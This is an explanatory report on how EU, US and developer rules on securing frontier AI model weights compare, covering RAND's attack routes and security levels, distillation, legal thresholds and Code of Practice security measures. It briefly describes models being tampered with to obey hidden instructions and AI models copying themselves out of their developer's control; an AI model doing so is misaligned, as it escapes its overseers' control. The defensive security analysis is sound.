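# How EU, United States and developer rules on securing frontier AI models compare

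## What model weight security is and who makes rules for it

Model weight security means protecting the core file of an artificial intelligence (AI) model from theft, alteration and leaks. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable of their time, which a small number of companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build at great expense. For years these companies decided for themselves how well to guard the file, and from 2023 some published pledges about it. In 2025 the European Union and the State of California imposed legal duties. In June 2026 the United States president, citing national security, ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for cooperation with developers.

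### What a copied file gives away

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, consists of a design, called the architecture, and a very long list of numbers, called weights. EU texts call these numbers parameters. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs. The California law SB 53, reproduced in full in the AGORA (2025) archive of AI legislation, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

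Weights matter more than a company's other secrets because using stolen weights costs far less than training an equal model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), sets out the difference. A rival starting from nothing needs the data, the algorithms and an enormous amount of computing power. Estimates at the time put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which they may be able to work out from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND priced that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

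Theft also removes the model from its developer's supervision. A company that offers its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy running on someone else's machines, and it cannot recall the copy. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its day had leaked beyond recovery. It cited the leaks of Meta's language model in 2023 and of a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

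Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. A frontier model's file is terabytes in size, so copying it takes time and leaves traces in network traffic, and few employees need to read it directly. But an engineer can memorize a model's architecture. Research know-how is harder still to contain, since a short conversation can reveal some of it. RAND covers it in a separate study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

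### Theft, tampering, release and distillation

Stealing model weights means copying the file without permission. The thief may be a foreign intelligence service that breaks in over the network or an employee with a valid password. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice for a long time.

Tampering changes the numbers in a model file but leaves the file in place. An intruder could retrain a model to ignore a safety rule or obey a hidden instruction, and the developer would then serve the altered model to its customers. Measures that stop large files from leaving a building do little to prevent this. RAND's report covers theft, copying and mimicry but excludes model integrity. SB 53 covers both unauthorised modification and unauthorised transfer.

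An unauthorised release puts the weights where anyone can download them. It may follow a theft or come from a partner or employee who had a legitimate copy. A release makes the model available to every adversary, not just to one thief who keeps the weights private. Some developers publish weights on purpose, and RAND points out that securing particular copies then has no value.

Distillation does not require access to the weights file. The copier sends a model many questions through the ordinary customer interface and trains a second model to imitate the answers. The result is a new set of weights with some of the original model's abilities. Defense One (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude model with 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A busy honest customer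 could reach the average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a developer has to look for patterns across accounts.

The White House took up the complaint in April. In a memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo warned that foreign firms could release products that appear to match the originals on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and could strip out the safeguards, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. By July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was writing that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table", Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China*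 (2026). The figures for the campaigns come from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accused, but OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns in the same month as Anthropic, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the research institute IAPS.

Storing the weights securely does not prevent distillation, but RAND still counts distillation as a way of stealing a model. It also counts model extraction, a related technique in which the attacker tries to calculate the actual weights from the model's answers. Researchers have used extraction to recover one component of several OpenAI models through normal customer access. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether anyone could recover a whole model, with answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

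### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Most of the vocabulary of the field comes from the same RAND report. Its authors interviewed more than thirty people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and catalogued 38 routes to a model's weights in nine groups. The largest group, with seven routes, is physical: it starts with walking up to a server and ends with armed break-in and military takeover. Five routes go through people, among them bribery, extortion and placing a spy as a job candidate. Another five are peculiar to AI, including distillation and extraction. The remaining 21 are more familiar to security staff and cover:

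- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
- going round it, for example through a forgotten backup copy
- eavesdropping and reaching networks that are cut off from the internet
- attacking suppliers

Attackers have already used most of these routes against real organisations, though not necessarily against AI companies. Some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that lets an attacker remotely control any computer the cable is plugged into. Strong defences against one route do not make up for weak defences against another, because an attacker needs only one route that works.

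RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and asked its experts how feasible each route was for each class. They judged that eight of the 38 routes were probably beyond the first three classes but within reach of the fourth or fifth. A company worried only about criminals, and not states, can ignore those eight. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on these classes. A system is at a given level if it could probably stop attackers in the class with the same number. For SL5, RAND asks only that one could plausibly claim this.

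| Level | Attackers it answers to | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations (OC4) | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
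| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations (OC5) | The handful of operations such a state puts first |

The type of protection changes as the levels rise. At SL1 the company logs which account opened the weights and when, which helps explain a theft but does little to prevent one. At SL3 even authorised staff can no longer read the file directly and must work through software that limits copying. One arrangement RAND proposes would let a researcher run any code on the weights but take out only one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 80 years. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, because a compressed or partial copy may be good enough. A copy one-tenth the size would take about eight years. At SL5 every copy that is not serving customers sits on a network with no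 connection to the outside world, in a room from which even approved staff cannot carry large amounts of data.

The difference between SL2 and SL3 matters for judging a company's security claims because RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, meaning people who misuse legitimate access. RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and a later document, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, was written to specify it. RAND offered the levels as a guide for security teams and did not intend them as a compliance standard, so they don't oblige developers to reach a particular level.

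### Four sets of rules

**The European Union** imposes the most direct obligation. Article 55 of its AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and the physical infrastructure they run on (text from the law firm activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). In practice, these are models trained with more than a set amount of computing, and the duty has applied to them since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Act is binding but does not explain what "adequate" means. The Commission therefore published a voluntary companion, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts.

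A company that signs the Code states which attackers it intends to stop, puts matching protections in place and reports on them confidentially to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models. The report must also cover how far the protections align with international standards or other guidance, and the Code cites RAND's study as an example. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, expected regulators to presume that signatories who keep to the Code comply with the Act. According to the Code's opening page, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign must still provide the protection and show by other means that it has done so.

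**California** requires disclosure under SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025. The law covers developers of frontier models and puts heavier duties on those with large revenues, which must publish a frontier AI framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum for those practices, so a company may lawfully commit to weak ones, but it must carry out and comply with the framework it publishes.

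**The United States government** mainly asks developers to cooperate. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. It tells agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. It does not regulate how companies store their weights, and its confidentiality and insider-risk conditions apply to the government's access to models.

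Developers cannot opt out of the part of the scheme in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, assesses models and decides which count as "covered frontier models" (Breaking Defense, 2026). A separate presidential directive from the same month, NSPM-11, applies to the military and intelligence agencies, not the public. It requires them to protect frontier models from foreign theft while adopting them faster, as The Next Web reported in *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

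**The developers' own safety frameworks** are the oldest of the four. In these policies, a company pledges stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily and can change them. RAND said in 2024 that the frameworks often named the attackers a model should withstand but did not yet include concrete plans for stopping them, a gap that RAND's security levels could help fill.

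These frameworks are now tied to legal requirements. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators credit the major developers with making frameworks an industry practice, but say that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. The law therefore makes publication compulsory. The EU's Code likewise calls for a "Safety and Security Framework" from each signatory. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has drawn up a template that combines the requirements of the Code and SB 53 in one document. A large developer may therefore be able to use one description of its security for both governments, although EU law requires the protection to be adequate, while California law requires the company to publish its practices and keep to them.

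| Rules | Issuer | Binding on developers? | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | European Union; the Commission published the Code | The Act binds; the Code is voluntary | Protection, with confidential reporting |
| SB 53 | State of California | Yes | Disclosure, and keeping to what the company discloses |
| Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11 | President of the United States | Participation is voluntary; NSA assessment is not | Cooperation |
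| Safety frameworks | Each developer | Not in themselves; SB 53 holds large developers to the framework they publish | Protection at a level the developer chooses |

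## Working out which rules apply to a developer

A compliance team can answer most questions of scope if it knows how much computing power went into training each model and how much revenue the company and its affiliates had in the previous year. It also needs to know where the company offers or runs the model, and whether outsiders can download the weights. The team can't tell from these facts whether the federal scheme applies, because the government has not published its threshold.

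Computing power here means the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

### The EU test

The AI Act reserves its strictest model duties for general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. Mills lists more than 10,000 registered business users as a second trigger. In the Act, that figure is one sign of market reach that the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model itself, so a popular model below the compute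 threshold could still be covered.

The EU rules apply only if the provider also places the model on the EU market, regardless of its revenue or where it has its headquarters. However, the Code lets smaller signatories give less detail in their Model Reports. Models released since 2 August 2025 had to comply from the start, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer may therefore have an older model still in its transition period and a newer one that must already comply.

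The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, concluded from these requests that the office expects companies to have already tested their models against the criteria for systemic risk.

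### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code changes how a provider proves that it complies with Article 55, but not the duty itself. A signatory can point to its adherence to the Code, which will mean less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods of proof, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines for signatories.

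In early September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include most of the best-known Western developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Only the transparency and copyright chapters apply to many of these companies, because the Safety and Security chapter is for the few providers of the most advanced models.

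xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has made the same security commitments as OpenAI or Google but must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Including xAI, there are 22 signatories, fewer than the 26 or so initial signatories that Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025. The Commission gives no reason for the drop, and it warns that new signatures can take time to appear.

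Meta refused to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also missing from the list, though that alone does not show they refused.

A company that has not signed the Code has no set form to follow. Mätzler reports that the AI Office expects it to have complied with the Code's three chapters "another way", so the Code is likely to serve as a checklist even for non-signatories such as Meta. Such a company would have to explain which attackers it guards against and why its protection is adequate, and could not assume the Code's exemptions apply to it.

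### The state thresholds

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Under the definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold.

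Whether the law applies also depends on who did the computing. A frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that uses 10^24 operations to adapt someone else's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even though the model itself is above the threshold. A company that trains its own frontier model becomes a frontier developer when training starts, which may be months before release.

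The developer's duties then depend on its revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only these developers must publish a frontier AI framework. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about each model it releases and report critical safety incidents, but it need not disclose how it protects its weights. Because affiliates' revenues count, a group with high revenues cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

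New York and Illinois have copied these numbers. New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by computing power, but an amendment replaced that with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Illinois governor signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Latham & Watkins considers the threshold definitions in all three states materially identical (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

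The three state laws differ in geographic scope and exceptions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, and exempts accredited New York universities for their academic research. Illinois also requires a link to the state. These limits exclude few commercial developers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, all three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

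| Rules | Training compute | Revenue | Link to the place | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Above 10^25 (presumption) | No test | Model on the EU market | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million for the full duties | Users in California, on Crowell & Moring's reading | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 |
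| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Developed, deployed or operated in Illinois | 1 January 2027; framework from 2028 |
| Federal framework | Unpublished | None reported | None reported | August 2026, voluntary |

The 2028 date for Illinois comes from the bill as it stood before signature, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring put the number of models above 10^26 at only a handful in 2026, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. To account for this, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, but its recommendations go to the legislature and do not change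 the law by themselves.

### The federal threshold

A company cannot work out whether the NSA will count its model as a covered frontier model, because Executive Order 14409 keeps the benchmarking of models' hacking abilities classified. The White House has also withheld the framework that describes the review. According to Axios' *Scoop*, people briefed on the framework said it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

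A developer can still reasonably guess whether the framework will cover it. Axios' sources thought it would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems, so a lab should expect to be covered if its closed model rivals the leading ones, but not if it is well behind them. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) reported that the pledge the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has no legal force, so it does not change this guess.

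### Models with open weights

Publishing a model's weights affects scope differently under each set of rules. Article 53 of the AI Act exempts genuinely free and open models from some documentation duties, but only if they pose no systemic risk. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the open-source exemption does not cover frontier models. A month later, when Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026 without saying whether it would publish the weights, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that this choice decides Meta's duties under the Act. That holds only if Muse Wonder poses no systemic risk, and it almost certainly does pose one if it matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, as Meta claims.

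The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing something worse than a free alternative. The commitment also ends for any model once the developer publishes its weights or securely deletes them, but a signatory may release a model only after finding its systemic risks acceptable. The exemption covers only security, so the signatory's other commitments on systemic risk continue.

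The best downloadable model therefore sets the threshold for protection under the Code, and every stronger release raises it. If Meta published the weights of Muse Wonder and its claims about the model held up, signatories could argue that their older and smaller models no longer needed protection. Meta, which has not signed the Code, would then have relaxed the duties of companies that have. The threshold is unlikely to fall again, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

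The Code gives no test for "inferior", and the word is hard to apply to models with uneven strengths. Suppose a signatory compares its closed model with two open ones and gets these invented scores:

| Model | Hacking | Biology | Autonomous work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Open model A | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Open model B | 70 | 30 | 35 | 45 |

The closed model is inferior to model A on average but better at hacking, which might lead a criminal group to steal it. Model B is even better at hacking but weaker at everything else. The open models beat the closed one in every column only when combined. The Code's glossary rules out combining them, because "model" here means a single model version. The glossary also defines a model as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so on a literal reading a small or specialised open model cannot set the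 floor.

On the safest reading, the closed model is exempt only if it is worse than a single open model in every capability relevant to systemic risk. The Code lists fourteen kinds of capability as possible sources of such risk, including hacking, weapons-related knowledge, deception and evading human oversight. It also calls for an interpretation that serves the assessment and reduction of systemic risk, which counts against averaging across capabilities. Under this reading, the exemption would rarely apply to a model with any unusual strength.

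A signatory could borrow a method from elsewhere in the Code to show that its model qualifies for the security exemption. To treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which reduces some testing duties, a signatory must show that the new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, allowing for a negligible margin of error. It must also look for other differences that could raise the risk and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The drafters did not attach this test to the security exemption, and it would need a small change because equal scores would not show that a model is inferior, as the exemption requires. But a company that applied the test could defend its claim to the AI Office better than one that cited a single ranking. It would also have to test the full capabilities of both models, because a poorly tested closed model can look weaker than it is.

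SB 53 has no comparable exemption. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if a better one is free to download. The law disregards the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if they can find it in a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer therefore cannot argue that its model's advice on weapons is harmless because an open model gives the same advice. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, so the developer must publish a transparency report. It no longer has to describe how it secures those weights, because that requirement covers only unreleased ones.

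The federal framework reportedly excludes all open models. According to Axios, it also specifies that nothing in it restricts open models after release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes a narrower exclusion, covering open-weight models made by US companies. Because the text is unpublished, a foreign developer of open models cannot tell which version is right.

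### Three invented developers

The following companies do not exist, but their figures show how the tests combine.

| | Northlake | Varenne | Quillon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Large US lab selling a closed model worldwide | European lab selling a closed model | California drug developer using its model only internally |
| Training compute | 4.5 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Group revenue | $12 billion | $90 million | $3 billion |
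| AI Act, Article 55 | Applies | Applies | Probably does not apply |
| SB 53 | Full duties | Does not apply | Full duties, but no release reports |
| New York and Illinois | Full duties as they take effect | Do not apply | Apply if it develops or runs the model there |
| Federal framework | Likely candidate | Unlikely | Unlikely without a planned release |

**Northlake** trained a model with 1.5 trillion weights on 40 trillion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10^26 operations, and spent another 0.9 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning. The total, 4.5 × 10^26, is 45 times the EU threshold and 4.5 times the state threshold. Northlake has signed the Code, so it uses the Code to show that its protection is adequate, and it publishes a framework for California.

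Northlake also sells a cheaper model, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 has never covered this model, and the Code's security commitment no longer does, because an open model now outperforms it in every capability relevant to systemic risk. The Act has no such exemption, and Article 55 still requires adequate protection. Northlake should therefore keep a record of the comparison and maintain some basic security, in case the AI Office disagrees.

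**Varenne** built the model described at the start of this section, which has 200 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is well above the EU threshold but only 18% of the state threshold. Varenne's revenue is less than one percent of Northlake's, but this does not exempt it from Article 55. It must therefore provide the same kind of protection as Northlake under EU law, but it has no obligations under the American state laws.

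Varenne's next model will have 400 billion weights and be trained on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Varenne will become a frontier developer under California law when training begins, assuming that Californians can use its models. With revenue of $90 million, it would have to publish a transparency report when it releases the model, but not a framework. If a group with revenue of $2 billion bought control of Varenne, the group's revenue would count too, and Varenne would have to publicly describe how it secures its weights.

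**Quillon** trained a model with 1 trillion weights on 35 trillion tokens, and only its own chemists use it. SB 53 still applies in full because its definitions depend on training and revenue, and the law expressly covers internal use. Quillon must publish a framework that covers how it secures the model's weights. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It does not have to publish a transparency report because it has not deployed the model. Lending the model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation would not count as deployment either.

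Quillon's position in the EU is less certain. The model duties are aimed at models on the market, and recital 97 of the Act excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. If the model became essential to a service that Quillon sold in Europe, the exclusion would no longer apply.

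The Code is clearer for a signatory such as Northlake. Northlake's framework must take account of models it is developing or using as well as those it sells, and its security commitment covers a model's whole life. If Northlake intends to market a model, it must therefore protect that model from the development stage onward, even though the Model Report need only be submitted before the model goes on sale.

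The federal review fits Quillon poorly because it is designed for models nearing public release, and Quillon's model will never be released publicly. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release.

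## Building protection that meets the EU duty

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires an "adequate level" of protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, meaning the machines and buildings that hold it. It does not specify which attackers or techniques to protect against, or which standards to meet.

Recital 115, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, states that protection should last for the model's whole life and take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, unauthorised access, cyberattacks and attempts to bypass safety measures. Providers can achieve this by securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes protection against unauthorised access, release and theft as an explicit obligation under Article 55,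 but those three threats come from the recital and the Code. A provider that has not signed the Code must therefore work out what "adequate" means, with only the recital as a guide.

The Code gives its signatories more guidance. Under Commitment 6, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, protection is adequate if it keeps the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft "acceptable". Each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable but must set its criteria in advance. CSET notes that this prevents a provider from deciding to accept more risk just before a release.

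### Naming the attackers

Under Measure 6.1 a signatory writes a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers that its protections should stop. The goal must cover three groups:

- **Non-state outsiders.** The Code's glossary describes a team comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company.
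- **Insiders.** These include senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have got themselves hired. They also include AI models that copy themselves out of the company's control. The definition extends to accidental leaks.
- **"Other expected threat actors".** The glossary does not define this group.

The first two groups correspond to the crime syndicates and insiders in RAND's third attacker class, so a signatory that protects only against them is aiming at roughly SL3. But a system reaches SL3 only if it could probably stop such attackers, whereas the Code doesn't say how likely a signatory must be to stop them. Two signatories could therefore name the same attackers and accept very different chances of failure. A careful Security Goal would state how confident the company needs to be that its protections would work.

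The signatory must also consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. A model that writes good marketing copy mostly interests commercial thieves. Intelligence services would have a reason to steal a successor that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, so a signatory that expects to build one should revise the goal before training it.

### Choosing and staging the protections

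Measure 6.2 requires "appropriate" protections that meet the Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4 of the Code. Copying what other developers do may not be enough. The glossary defines best practice as what model providers accept as best, and the state of the art as going beyond that. According to the Code's recitals, signatories will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out systemic risk.

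A company may phase in the protections as a model's capabilities grow. This makes sense during training, when early versions can do little and engineers need to work with them quickly. But an unfinished model can still be worth stealing, because a thief who takes a copy after 90% of the training only has to pay for the last 10%, if they have suitable data and know how to continue.

Staging also requires forecasts. In its Safety and Security Framework, a signatory must divide each main systemic risk into tiers based on capabilities and outline the security needed at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

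Suppose Northlake, the invented lab from the previous section, expects to reach its next tier in 14 months. At that tier it plans to keep the weights in an isolated facility, which takes 18 months to build. Even if Northlake starts building today, the model will be ready four months before the facility. If the risk would be unacceptable without the facility, Northlake must either find other protections that make the risk acceptable before going ahead, or hold the model back.

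### What Appendix 4 requires

Appendix 4 has five parts with 25 objectives between them. Each objective comes with at least one listed measure for achieving it.

| Part | Objectives | Main listed measures |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | Keep intruders off the network; reduce the risk from phishing, malware and software flaws | Multi-factor authentication, zero trust architecture, email filtering, rules for removable media, regular updates |
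| 4.2 Stored weights | Account for every copy; prevent unauthorised copying and access | Register of storage locations, copy alerts, encryption, confidential computing, restricted data centres |
| 4.3 Interfaces to weights | Limit who and what can reach the weights, and how much can leave | Approved lists of people and software, code reviews, output limits |
| 4.4 Insiders | Protect against theft and sabotage by people or models | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes, checks on training data |
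| 4.5 Security assurance | Confirm that the protections meet the Security Goal; detect and respond to attacks | Outside reviews, simulated attacks, bug bounties, monitoring tools, a response team |

**General security** mostly consists of measures that any well-run company takes. The most demanding is zero trust architecture, in which the network checks every request for access, even from a computer inside the office, so a stolen laptop or password gives an intruder less access.

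To protect **stored weights**, the company keeps a register of every device that holds a copy and gets an alert if someone copies the weights to a device it does not manage. It encrypts the file in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and stores the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built to hold secrets. To run the model, the company decrypts the weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

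Decrypted weights are still exposed while the model runs, because whoever controls a computer's operating system can normally read its memory. The listed safeguard is confidential computing, in which the processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the operating system cannot read. The processor can also attest, or prove with a digital signature, which software is running there.

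These measures cover "unreleased" parameters, a term the glossary does not define. Because Commitment 6 applies until the weights are publicly downloadable or securely deleted, the term must include the weights of a model that customers already use over the internet.

In Appendix 4.3, an **interface** is any software through which a person or program can reach the weights, such as a debugging tool or the system that answers customers. The company approves each user and program by name and checks the list at least every six months. Its security team reviews the interfaces' code for leaks, or automated tools do so to the highest standard the company uses for other sensitive code. Limits on output slow a thief who gets through. The company must also limit the number of people who can reach the weights without these controls.

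**The insider measures** start with background checks on anyone who might obtain access to unreleased weights, including access to change them. These checks can catch a spy who applies for a job, but not an engineer who is honest when hired and takes a bribe years later. To guard against such bribes, a company relies more on the interface limits and on the "personnel integrity testing" listed in Appendix 4.5. The Code does not explain that term, but a company might test employees by staging a fake bribe to see whether they report it.

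Sandboxes, closed environments for running code, reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. The only listed measure against sabotage is checking the training data for tampering. This would not reveal that someone had altered the finished weights, so a company worried about that needs further checks, such as comparing the weights file with a digital fingerprint taken when training ended.

The wording on **security assurance** gives signatories the most discretion. They need independent outside reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company with a strong security team can decide that it does not need them. Red-teaming, in which a friendly team simulates attacks, must be frequent but only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". The requirements for detection tools on all networks and devices, and for a team that responds to their alerts, have no such qualifier.

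A company could complete all five parts and still neglect some of what recital 115 mentions. Appendix 4 focuses on weights and has no objective for protecting algorithms or keeping training data secret. Commitment 6 covers "models" and their physical infrastructure more generally, and the Article 55 duty is also broader than the appendix. A company would be prudent to protect research code and datasets too, especially if they would help a thief use or improve stolen weights.

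### Replacing a listed measure

Signatories must meet the objectives in Appendix 4, but they may replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, for example because of how their computer systems work. They do not need permission beforehand, but they must justify the alternative in their Model Report.

The wording of each objective determines how effective a replacement measure must be. Some objectives call for "prevention" of an event, others only for "reduction of the risk". Better logs, which help explain a theft afterwards, might help reduce a risk but cannot replace a measure meant to prevent access.

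Suppose Northlake runs its main model for its own researchers on older servers whose chips do not support confidential computing. The objective is the "prevention of unauthorised access to model parameters during use". Longer encryption keys for the disks would not help, because the weights are decrypted while the model runs. Northlake has to work out who confidential computing would have stopped and find another way to keep them out.

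1. **Administrators, and intruders with an administrator's password.** Northlake removes remote logins and administrator accounts from the servers. Staff can change the software only by installing a complete new version that two people have approved and signed.
2. **Someone who installs altered software.** A Trusted Platform Module in each server records what the machine loaded when it started. A separate system releases the decryption key only if that record matches the approved version.
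3. **Someone who can reach the hardware.** The servers stand in locked, monitored cages. Opening a server cuts its power, which clears the memory.
4. **Someone who gets through anyway.** The servers have one connection to the rest of the company, and Northlake caps how much data can leave through it.

The Security Goal should determine the size of the cap. Northlake's model has 1.5 trillion weights, which take up 3 terabytes at two bytes each. With a cap of 2 gigabytes a day, copying the file would take 1,500 days, or about four years. But if Northlake follows RAND's advice and assumes that a useful copy could be ten times smaller, copying it would take only 150 days. The Code's minimum outside attacker can spend "several months" on an operation, so this cap is too loose. At half a gigabyte a day, the smaller copy would take 600 days. An employee could wait that long, so the cap can only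 supplement the other three steps.

Northlake then gives a red team a working administrator's password and asks it to read the weights from memory. If the team succeeds, Northlake has to fix the design or move the model to newer chips. Otherwise, Northlake has evidence for its justification.

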